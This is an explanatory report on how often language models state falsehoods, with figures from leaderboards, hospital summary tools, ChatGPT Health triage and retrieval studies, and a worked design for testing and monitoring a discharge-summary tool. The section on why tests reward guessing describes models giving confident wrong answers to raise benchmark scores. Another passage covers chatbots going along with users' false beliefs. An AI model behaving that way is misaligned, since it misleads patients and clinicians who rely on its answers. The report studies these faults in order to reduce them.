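| Groups differ in their base rates and the model measures the risk well | Reduces accuracy if the correction equalises outcomes | The real outcome is equally common at each score, and better data do not change the ranking |

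Data are hardest to collect on people the institution turned away. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold and comparing their repayment with that of its other borrowers. Some of the extra loans would default, but without them the lender could keep rejecting creditworthy people and never find out. A court cannot so freely release defendants it considers dangerous as an experiment, but comparing the outcomes of strict and lenient judges' decisions can provide some of the same information.

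Federal agencies could help settle the dispute over state laws. M-26-04 already lets agencies ask vendors what they changed to comply with them. If a vendor kept the earlier version of its model, an agency could run both versions on cases with known outcomes and compare their errors for each group. The administration would have the documented example it lacks if the altered version were less accurate, and the result would support the civil rights groups if it were more accurate.

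## How often current systems state falsehoods, and whether the rate can reach zero

A language model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, so its error rate means little unless we also know how often it declines. The newest models give between a few and about 12 wrong answers per 100 hard factual questions, and the model that gives the most wrong answers also gives the most correct ones. On some narrow tasks, letting the model look up facts brings the rate of false statements close to zero.

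### Why training produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, which produces a base model by teaching it to imitate a huge body of text. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of deciding whether a given statement is true, where half of the test statements are true and half are random errors. They prove that a base model's rate of false outputs is at least about twice its error rate on this easier task.

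Suppose the training text contains no information about a fifth of the birthdays that people ask about. When the model is asked whether a stated birthday is correct, it can only guess for that fifth, and half of those guesses will be wrong, so its overall error rate is 10%. Producing the birthday itself is harder, and the model will get at least about 20% wrong.

Nobody can list everything the training text leaves out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing. If many birthdays appear exactly once in the text, many equally obscure ones probably don't appear at all. The share of examples that appear once is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about something absent from the text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts some corrections, two of which total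 only about one percentage point with a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person.

The remaining correction depends on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies in the text. The first stage of training pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for matching those frequencies. But people who write down a birthday usually know it, so a model that imitates them learns to state a date even when it has no information about the person.

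Some errors have other causes. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. The model processes tokens, not single letters, which makes counting letters harder. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

### Why tests reward guessing

A second stage of training is supposed to make the model more useful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues think models still state falsehoods after it partly because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

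They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns it *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 points on average, which is zero when *p* is 0.9. A model that is 95% confident gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 80% confident loses a point.

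Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong.

| Scoring rule | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a wrong answer (*t* = 0) | 70 | 76 |
| Penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 70 | 52 |
| Penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) | 70 | −140 |

The usual scoring rule ranks the guesser first, even though 24 of its 100 answers are false and another 6 are right only by luck. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add the penalty for wrong answers to the main tests, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect if the main tests still rewarded guessing.

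Their argument shows that the incentive exists, but they don't measure how much hallucination it causes. The rule also doesn't aim for zero errors. A calibrated model that follows it at *t* = 0.9 will still be wrong almost one time in ten on the least certain answers it gives. For a drug dose, the threshold would have to be much higher. The authors accept that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer causes, but consider that impractical for a general test because the harm differs so much between uses.

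### What the impossibility proofs assume

Kalai and Vempala published the first version of the rare-fact proof as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The proof covers only calibrated models, so it doesn't show that every language model must state falsehoods. It also leaves out users' questions and the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the proof counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the documents that the training text came from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it stated something true that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

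The 2025 version adds questions and abstention, and its bound applies to statements that are actually false. It still assumes the facts are arbitrary, so knowing one person's birthday gives no clue to anyone else's. Many medical facts are more regular. A model that has never seen a particular drug might correctly infer from a name ending in "-pril" that it lowers blood pressure. The proof also assumes everything in the training text is true. Real text contains mistakes, which would normally raise the error rate above the bound.

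Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for every system. They describe a simple program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, for example, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. The program never hallucinates if its database is correct. The proof doesn't apply to this program, which isn't calibrated because it abstains far more often than the people who wrote the training text did.

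Developers can move a language model in the same direction after the first stage of training, so the proof sets no minimum error rate for a finished product. The rare-fact bound is also largely irrelevant to an AI scribe, because the facts it needs are in the recording of the consultation. Inventing a blood test is more like miscounting the letters in a word the model has just received, and a better model can make fewer such mistakes.

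Abstention has limits, however. Kalai and colleagues describe other proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A system that abstains when unsure must also detect that it is unsure, which it won't do if its training text or the patient's record contains a convincing error. A system that abstained from every question would state no falsehoods, but it couldn't help patients.

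A rate of zero is therefore possible for a system that answers a limited set of questions and declines to answer the rest. A hospital cannot determine from proofs how many questions such a system would still answer.

### Rates for the newest models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It raises a model's score for each right answer, lowers it by the same amount for each wrong one, and does not penalize abstaining. This matches the penalty of 1 in the table above, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero.

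Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The difference implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly and abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 9% or so.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. That total also includes partial answers and abstentions. The rate is about 12 in 21, or 57%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and 4% for both Argon and Carbon, two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

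| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | About 12 | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At most about 65 | At most about 4 | 4% |

The limits for Gemini follow from the published figures. Even if it had answered none of the questions correctly, a 4% rate would mean at most four wrong answers in 100. Its net score was no higher than 64, the lowest of the top three results, so it cannot have answered many more than 65 questions correctly.

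Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. If Gemini 4 Argon answered 60 questions correctly, it would make fewer than two errors and score about 46. This comparison puts Claude at a slight disadvantage, because nobody had told the models to answer only when they were 90% confident. With that instruction, Claude might have abstained more.

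OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a net score of 44 on an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. No model in that edition answered more than 67% of questions correctly, so GPT-6 Astra gave at most about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, so scores from different editions are hard to compare.

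Progress has still been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Most of the improvement seems to come from greater factual knowledge. If Claude Fable 5.2 had given a wrong answer to every question it didn't answer correctly, its net score would still have been 58.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026) scores abstention more strictly. It gives models outpatient prescriptions from India and counts the details they make up. Leaving a field empty is correct if the prescription has nothing there, but it is a fault if the text is clear, or hard to read but recoverable. A model therefore can't do well by leaving everything blank.

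The models tested are slightly older than those on the current leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made up an average of 2.95 details per run, about one of which concerned medicines. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 made up the fewest details and Claude Opus 5 made up the most. No model came close to zero invented details about medicines, where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

### Why Stanford's range runs from 22% to 94%

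Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates between 22% and 94% for 26 models, taken from an earlier round of AA-Omniscience. These rates are easy to misread because they cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. When OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part. The 94% is not the share of all its answers that were false.

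Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. One gets 85 right and abstains on 5, so it gives wrong answers to 10 of the 15 questions it doesn't get right, a rate of 67%. The other gets 20 right and abstains on 70, so its rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. By this measure, the more accurate model looks more than five times worse, although both give the same number of wrong answers.

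Real models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 61%, compared with 26% for the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, yet Stanford HAI lists Opus among the models with the strongest overall results. On the later leaderboard that GPT-6 Astra led, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably abstained on nearly every question.

The rates vary widely mainly because developers have made different choices about when their models should abstain, and these choices can change quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 92% in the Stanford report, while Gemini 4's is now 4%. The questions have changed since the report, but dropping some easy ones could hardly explain such a large fall.

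The same report gives much lower rates for a test in which models summarise news articles. The 15 best models added false information between 1.8% and 5.4% of the time. The model doesn't have to remember the facts, because they are in the article. An AI scribe's task is closer to this test, although a consultation with two people talking over each other is harder to summarise than a news article.

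Stanford's summary of its findings also conflates the 22% to 94% range with the results of a separate test of how models handle false beliefs. In that test, the accuracy of OpenAI's older GPT-4o fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when users stated a false belief as their own. Models did much better when the user attributed the false belief to someone else. This weakness matters in medicine, where patients often describe their own mistaken beliefs, but it is a different fault from guessing at an obscure fact.

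### Record-reading assistants in hospitals

Bodanki and colleagues studied a record-reading assistant from Epic, a medical-records software company, across seven hospitals. Their August 2026 preprint covers 706 summaries, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single factual statements and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in 671 summaries as hallucinations.

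The figure is a share of statements, not of summaries. The average summary contained about 60 statements, and the detector flagged about seven of them. Even if the false statements are concentrated in the worst summaries, a doctor reading one of these summaries should expect it to contain some.

The true rate could be noticeably higher or lower, because doctors validated the detector on only five summaries. They agreed with it on 97% of 295 statements, but if 12% of statements were false, they would agree 88% of the time with a detector that never flagged anything. The rate would be about 9% if the 3% of disagreements were all false alarms, and about 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. In the Scout trial, most of the flags that researchers checked by hand were false alarms.

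The assistant used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Because notes repeat one another, this figure doesn't measure how many relevant facts the assistant left out, but it gives a hospital good reason to check for omissions. When the assistant generated summaries twice, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning.

A pilot in which doctors used AI to draft discharge summaries produced much lower figures. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), doctors reported missing information in 25% of the summaries they assessed for safety, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in 2%. Factual mistakes are also false statements, so the 2% figure alone understates how often the summaries contained falsehoods.

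If these summaries were also about 60 statements long and each faulty one contained a single false statement, fewer than 0.4% of statements would be false, compared with 12% for Epic's assistant. The tools, tasks and counting methods all differ. Busy doctors report the mistakes they notice, whereas a detector checks every statement and raises false alarms.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reported that GPT-4, an older model, hallucinated in 42% of its summaries of 100 emergency visits and left out relevant information in 47%. Only 33% of its summaries had no errors, compared with 10% for the even older GPT-3.5. Most errors were unlikely to do much harm, but three could have caused permanent harm or worse.

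### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public advice about symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of its safety. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, and compared the 960 responses with the doctors' judgement.

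ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of cases that needed no urgent care, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well but did worse when the danger was less apparent. Playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender.

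Most of these errors are wrong judgements, not hallucinations. In one asthma case, the tool correctly identified early signs of respiratory failure and then advised the patient to wait. A triage tool therefore needs a separate limit on missed emergencies.

The researchers also wrote the cases themselves, so the 52% is not the share of real emergencies that the tool misses. A set with more strokes and fewer borderline cases would have produced a lower figure. They did not test how well nurses on a phone line would have handled the same cases. OpenAI may have improved the tool since February, but the result shows how poorly a product can perform when millions of people are already using it. OpenAI had reported about 40 million daily users within weeks of the launch.

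### How retrieval, reasoning and uncertainty estimates help

In retrieval, a program searches a trusted source and gives the results to the model before it answers. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) measured its effect on a task where models match phrases in medical text to codes in SNOMED, a standard list of medical concepts. Without retrieval, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes the models wrote did not exist. With retrieval, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each produced only one nonexistent code in the test.

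The results without retrieval also fit the rare-fact explanation. When the researchers counted each distinct code only once, the share of invented codes rose to between 19.5% and 52.5%. The models apparently produced common codes correctly and repeatedly, but made up many of the rarer ones.

Retrieval works especially well here because the program can look up every valid code. But this measure would not count a real code that is wrong for the patient as a hallucination. Retrieval is less effective when the model has to interpret what it finds. Epic's assistant worked from patients' own notes and still produced many statements that the detector flagged. When a search finds nothing useful, a model trained to guess may guess anyway.

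Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most when they already have the information they need. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and reliably counts one D, a task that DeepSeek-V3 failed.

More reasoning helps much less with facts the model has never learned. On the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, raising Claude Fable 5.2 from its "high" to its "max" setting increased right answers from 77% to 79% and reduced wrong ones from about 13% to 12%. Because these figures are rounded, the actual fall in wrong answers could be close to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the higher "xhigh" setting.

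A system can use an estimate of its uncertainty to decide when to abstain. One method is to ask it the same question several times and have it abstain if the answers disagree. This would have worked for Kalai's birthday, because DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used an automated checker to examine answers from four versions of a system that answers questions about heart treatment. When the checker flagged all four versions on the same item, experts confirmed a hallucination 56.4% of the time, compared with 26% when it flagged only one. A hospital could use this difference to decide which answers to check first, but even a flag on all four versions does not reliably indicate a hallucination.

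However, 31 of the 59 items that experts confirmed as hallucinations affected all four versions. If the versions made the same mistake, comparing their answers would not have revealed it. The checker was also unreliable. Of its 606 flags, only 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were its own errors, and most of the rest came from differences between sources. About two thirds of the confirmed items involved a wrong numerical threshold or a distorted recommendation, which a tired doctor could easily miss.

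Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that chatbots often repeated and elaborated on false medical details in a user's question, but that adding a simple warning to the prompt meaningfully reduced the problem.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a model that hospitals in Taiwan used to prepare notes for nurses starting a new shift. The model sometimes reported an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers told it not to add or infer values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still considered the risk unacceptable. The software now shows nurses the recorded vital signs directly. The developers kept the model for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

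## How a limit on false statements could be written and tested

Hospitals have begun using language models to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and what care the patient should get next. A false statement in a summary can lead that doctor to prescribe the wrong drug, and an omission can leave an important test result unread. A minimum requirement for such a tool could read as follows.

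| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The tool drafts summaries for adults leaving general medical and surgical wards. The limits apply to the draft, before a doctor edits it. |
| Unit | Each summary counts once, however many errors of one kind it contains. |
| Severity | An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrects it. Other errors are minor. |
| Hallucinations | At most 1 summary in 1,000 contains a major hallucination, and at most 1 in 20 contains a minor one. |
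| Omissions | At most 1 summary in 100 leaves out a diagnosis, an allergy, a change of medicine, a test result still awaited or a follow-up appointment. |
| Operating conditions | The test uses a random sample of recent discharges from hospitals like those that will use the tool, with the same model, instructions and record system. |
| Abstention | The tool may decline to draft at most 1 summary in 20. Failed attempts count as abstentions. |
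| Confidence | For each limit, the highest rate compatible with the test results, at 95% confidence, is below the limit. |
| Withdrawal | The hospital repeats the test after any change to the model or its instructions. It suspends the tool if doctors find major hallucinations in three or more of the 500 drafts they check each month. |

The numbers are examples, and a hospital could justify stricter or looser limits. The limits apply to drafts because errors in the signed summaries would also depend on how carefully the doctors checked the drafts.

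### Which errors to count

The split between major and minor errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues' *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). They all worked for Tortus AI and used the framework to improve the company's note-writing product.

The study had 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations, mostly mock primary care appointments. In nearly all the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then looked for relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

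| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Major errors | Errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 0.4 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 3.8 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations per note. The percentages make omissions look only about twice as common because hallucinations are counted as a share of the notes and omissions as a share of the much longer transcripts. A hallucination was more likely to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A requirement that limited only hallucinations would therefore have missed most of the major errors.

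A rate of 1.47% works out at about one major hallucination for every five notes, which is more frequent than the percentage makes it sound. The model requirement counts summaries rather than sentences because each patient goes home with one summary, and because a tool could meet a per-sentence limit by padding its drafts with true but trivial sentences. Differences in unit also make published figures hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

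Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were inventions and 56 denied a relevant fact. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan for the patient's care, which other staff may follow without having heard the consultation.

Asgari and colleagues also graded major errors by how badly they could injure patients, up to multiple deaths. The model requirement has only two classes because nobody could test a separate limit on the rarest errors. To test a limit of one fatal error in a million summaries, doctors would have to check about three million.

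Omissions are harder to define than hallucinations, since every summary has to leave things out. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a program that learns which sentences doctors usually carry over from a patient's notes and flags those missing from an AI summary. Two doctors reviewed its flags for 25 hospital admissions. On average, each summary had 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions that at least one of the doctors confirmed.

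Doctors leave out many of the same things as AI tools. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six doctors each wrote those six notes by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The fixed list in the model requirement avoids arguments over each case, but it will miss an unusual fact that matters, such as a pacemaker that rules out a certain scan. A hospital could address this by also requiring that the tool leave out no more than its doctors do.

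### When the tool may decline

A penalty for wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, gives developers a reason to build a tool that abstains when unsure. The cap of 1 in 20 prevents the tool from passing by drafting only the easy summaries.

The test must also count cases in which the software fails to produce an output. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital after excluding six cases in which the software had failed to produce one. If counted as abstentions, these six failures in about 300 attempts would use up two fifths of the number permitted. Doctors who did not know which summaries were AI-generated gave the two versions similar scores for correctness. But both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in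 85.3%, and they rejected nine AI summaries outright.

A tool needs to estimate its confidence in each statement so that it can abstain at the right times. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes how to check these estimates by grouping statements with similar confidence and counting how many are correct. If the tool is 92% confident on average but right only 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 17 percentage points and will abstain too rarely.

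### How many summaries a test needs

Suppose a tool puts a major hallucination in a share *p* of its summaries. Each summary then has a probability of 1 − *p* of containing none. If the summaries are independent, the probability that all *n* summaries in a test contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A tool exactly at the limit has a *p* of 0.001. The test should be long enough that such a tool would have at most a 5% chance of making no errors, so 0.999ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. This means *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 clean summaries.

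If a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below a small limit *p* therefore takes about 3/*p* clean cases. This approximation works because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Asgari and colleagues eliminated major omissions in one experiment, but it had only 25 notes. Even if those notes were a random sample, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of major omissions would be about 11%.

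If one summary contains a major hallucination, the test needs about 4,740 cases, because the calculation must also include the probability of exactly one error. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. With two errors, the test needs about 6,300 cases.

The developer must choose the number of cases and permitted errors in advance. Otherwise it could plan for 2,995 cases and extend the test to 4,740 if it found one error, which would raise the chance of passing a tool whose error rate is exactly at the limit from 5% to almost 8%. Repeated attempts would raise the chance further. If the same tool took the 2,995-case test 20 times, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least once.

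A test that allows no errors also fails many good tools. A tool that hallucinates in 1 summary in 10,000 has a tenth of the error rate the limit allows, yet it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 cases and failing the test. The longer test, which allows one error, would fail the same tool only about 8% of the time.

Testing the omission limit requires no additional cases. Up to 20 of the 2,995 summaries could lack an item from the list, and the upper bound on the omission rate would still be below 1 in 100.

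Tests of this size are affordable. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 for each note they checked, so having two doctors check 2,995 notes would cost about £30,000. The record of a hospital stay is much longer than the transcript of one appointment, so checking against it would cost several times more, but a developer can spread that cost over every hospital that buys the tool.

### From 1 in 1,000 to the rates for safety functions

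The same calculation gives much less encouraging results for machinery. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, has four safety integrity levels, each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The rate is measured per demand for functions that act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for those that act often or continuously.

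| Level | Failures per demand must be below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour must be below | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The limit for discharge summaries is the same as the level 3 limit per demand, but meeting it would not by itself put the tool at level 3, because the standard also prescribes how engineers must develop and check the software. It relies heavily on these methods because software fails from design faults, not wear. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating level 4 software, while another acknowledges that very high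 reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. In one, engineers plot how quickly a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the line to estimate later rates. For one experimental program, the line reached the required rate after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would have taken 340,000 years.

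The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers could not rule out rare joint failures without running the impossibly long test that voting was meant to avoid. A hospital that uses a second language model to check the first faces the same difficulty, because both models may make errors on the same records.

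*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an assessor knows nothing else about a system, a period without failure gives only a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure. An assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of failure-free testing that a system will probably run for a million hours without failure must essentially have believed that before the test.

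Other evidence adds less than engineers might hope. If a company's last ten projects all met their reliability targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so, which leaves far too much doubt for an aircraft. A mathematical proof can add confidence, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world.

The Dutch hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week that Mehri and colleagues studied. If a tool passed the test with no major hallucinations in 2,995 summaries and then drafted all of that hospital's discharge summaries, the 50% rule implies that the chance of a major hallucination within three weeks would still be about even.

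Neither paper implies that a limit of 1 in 1,000 is untestable. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could establish even extreme reliability for a system that handles one input a month, if they could run and check each test in a tenth of a second. A computer can draft thousands of summaries from old records in a day, but doctors take longer to check them, which limits a feasible test to thousands of cases rather than billions.

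### What can make the calculation wrong

The formula assumes that errors in different summaries are independent. But a tool that misreads one ward's form may repeat the error for every patient there. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per ward and *r* measures how similar cases in the same ward are. With 30 cases from each of 100 wards and an *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9. The 3,000 clean summaries would then count as only about 770 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 250. Testers can limit this increase by taking fewer cases from each of more wards.

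Reviewers also miss errors. If they find only four in five major hallucinations, the test needs 3,744 summaries with no detected error, rather than 2,995. The record they use as ground truth may also be wrong, and reviewers won't count an error that a draft copies from it.

AI graders are cheaper than doctors, and some researchers now rely on them. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a language model scored summaries written by doctors and by AI against newborn babies' records. Clinicians only helped design and validate the marking scheme. These graders can raise many false alarms, as happened in the Scout trial. Doctors can dismiss a false alarm by reading the record, but normally nobody checks the summaries the grader passes. Even if doctors checked 300 of these and found no errors, the grader could still be missing a major hallucination in 1 summary in 100,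 which is ten times the limit.

Lin and Welch's results suggest that missed errors are common. Their program found an average of 5.6 doctor-confirmed omissions per summary, while a pipeline that used a language model to judge every sentence in the notes found 3.3. But their program learned from doctors' past choices, so it may overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out.

A test also loses its value once the developer has used it to improve the tool. Asgari and colleagues compared different instructions on the same consultations, so their best results may partly reflect instructions that happened to suit those 25 cases. The consultations are also public, and newer models may have been trained on them. Mehri and colleagues avoided this problem by using private records from April 2025 to test a model whose training data ended in October 2023.

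A small change to a tool can make an earlier test result useless. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues told the model to list the facts in a transcript before writing the note, hoping to organise the details more precisely. The 25 notes it produced contained 25 major hallucinations, up from 4 in an earlier experiment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairs can also introduce new faults. At the Dutch hospital, the software vendor chose the model and kept its exact instructions secret, so the hospital would depend on the vendor to report a change.

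Finally, the same tool can perform differently for different users. Staff at one hospital may write full notes, while staff at another copy forward yesterday's notes, including the errors. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. In a review of 30 studies cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, only two tested their systems on data from an institution or population not involved in development.

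### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use test data to set the threshold below which a tool abstains, and they come with a mathematical guarantee. For example, a tool might give each statement in a draft a confidence score between 0 and 1, delete the statements that score below the threshold, and leave those points to the doctor.

To set the threshold, doctors check 999 past drafts. For each draft, they write down the highest score the tool gave any false statement, or zero if every statement was true. They sort these 999 numbers from lowest to highest and use the 990th as the threshold. From then on, the tool deletes every statement that scores at or below it.

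A new summary will still contain a false statement only if its number is above the threshold. If the new case comes from the same population as the other 999, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the probability that the summary still contains a false statement is at most 1%. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

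The guarantee holds whether or not the scores are well calibrated. If the scores are poor, false statements will have high scores, the threshold will rise, and the tool will delete more true statements.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs at least 999 past cases. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score of any false statement among them. With fewer, the tool could meet the guarantee only by deleting every statement.

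Even 999 cases are too few for the confidence the model requirement specifies. The guarantee holds only on average over the sets of past cases the hospital might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. With 999 cases, the 95% upper bound on the actual error rate is about 3 in 1,000, the same as after 999 clean tests. To be 95% confident of a rate below 1 in 1,000, the hospital again needs 2,995 cases.

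The guarantee is also an average over patients. A tool could leave false statements in 0.5% of summaries for 90% of patients and in 5.5% for the rest, and still meet a 1% limit overall. If the hospital opens a new ward or the vendor replaces the model, new cases no longer come from the same population and the guarantee no longer holds. Because the method deletes statements, it can turn hallucinations into omissions, so the tool also has to pass the test for omissions with the threshold in place.

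### Monitoring after release

Monthly checks detect a large deterioration more reliably than a small one. For a tool exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding three or more major hallucinations among 500 drafts is 1.4%, so the hospital would rarely suspend it by mistake. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, the check would have an 88% chance of catching the change in the first month. If it rose only to 1 in 200, the chance would be 46%.

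Reports from staff can reveal rare errors that a sample misses. In August 2026 ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. It investigates each report and shares its findings with whoever submitted it. If ten hospitals each report one allergy invented by an AI system, ECRI could discover a fault that each hospital would see as an isolated slip.

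Reports do not give an error rate, however, because nobody knows how many errors staff missed or how many summaries were correct. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected care. Both figures are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs.

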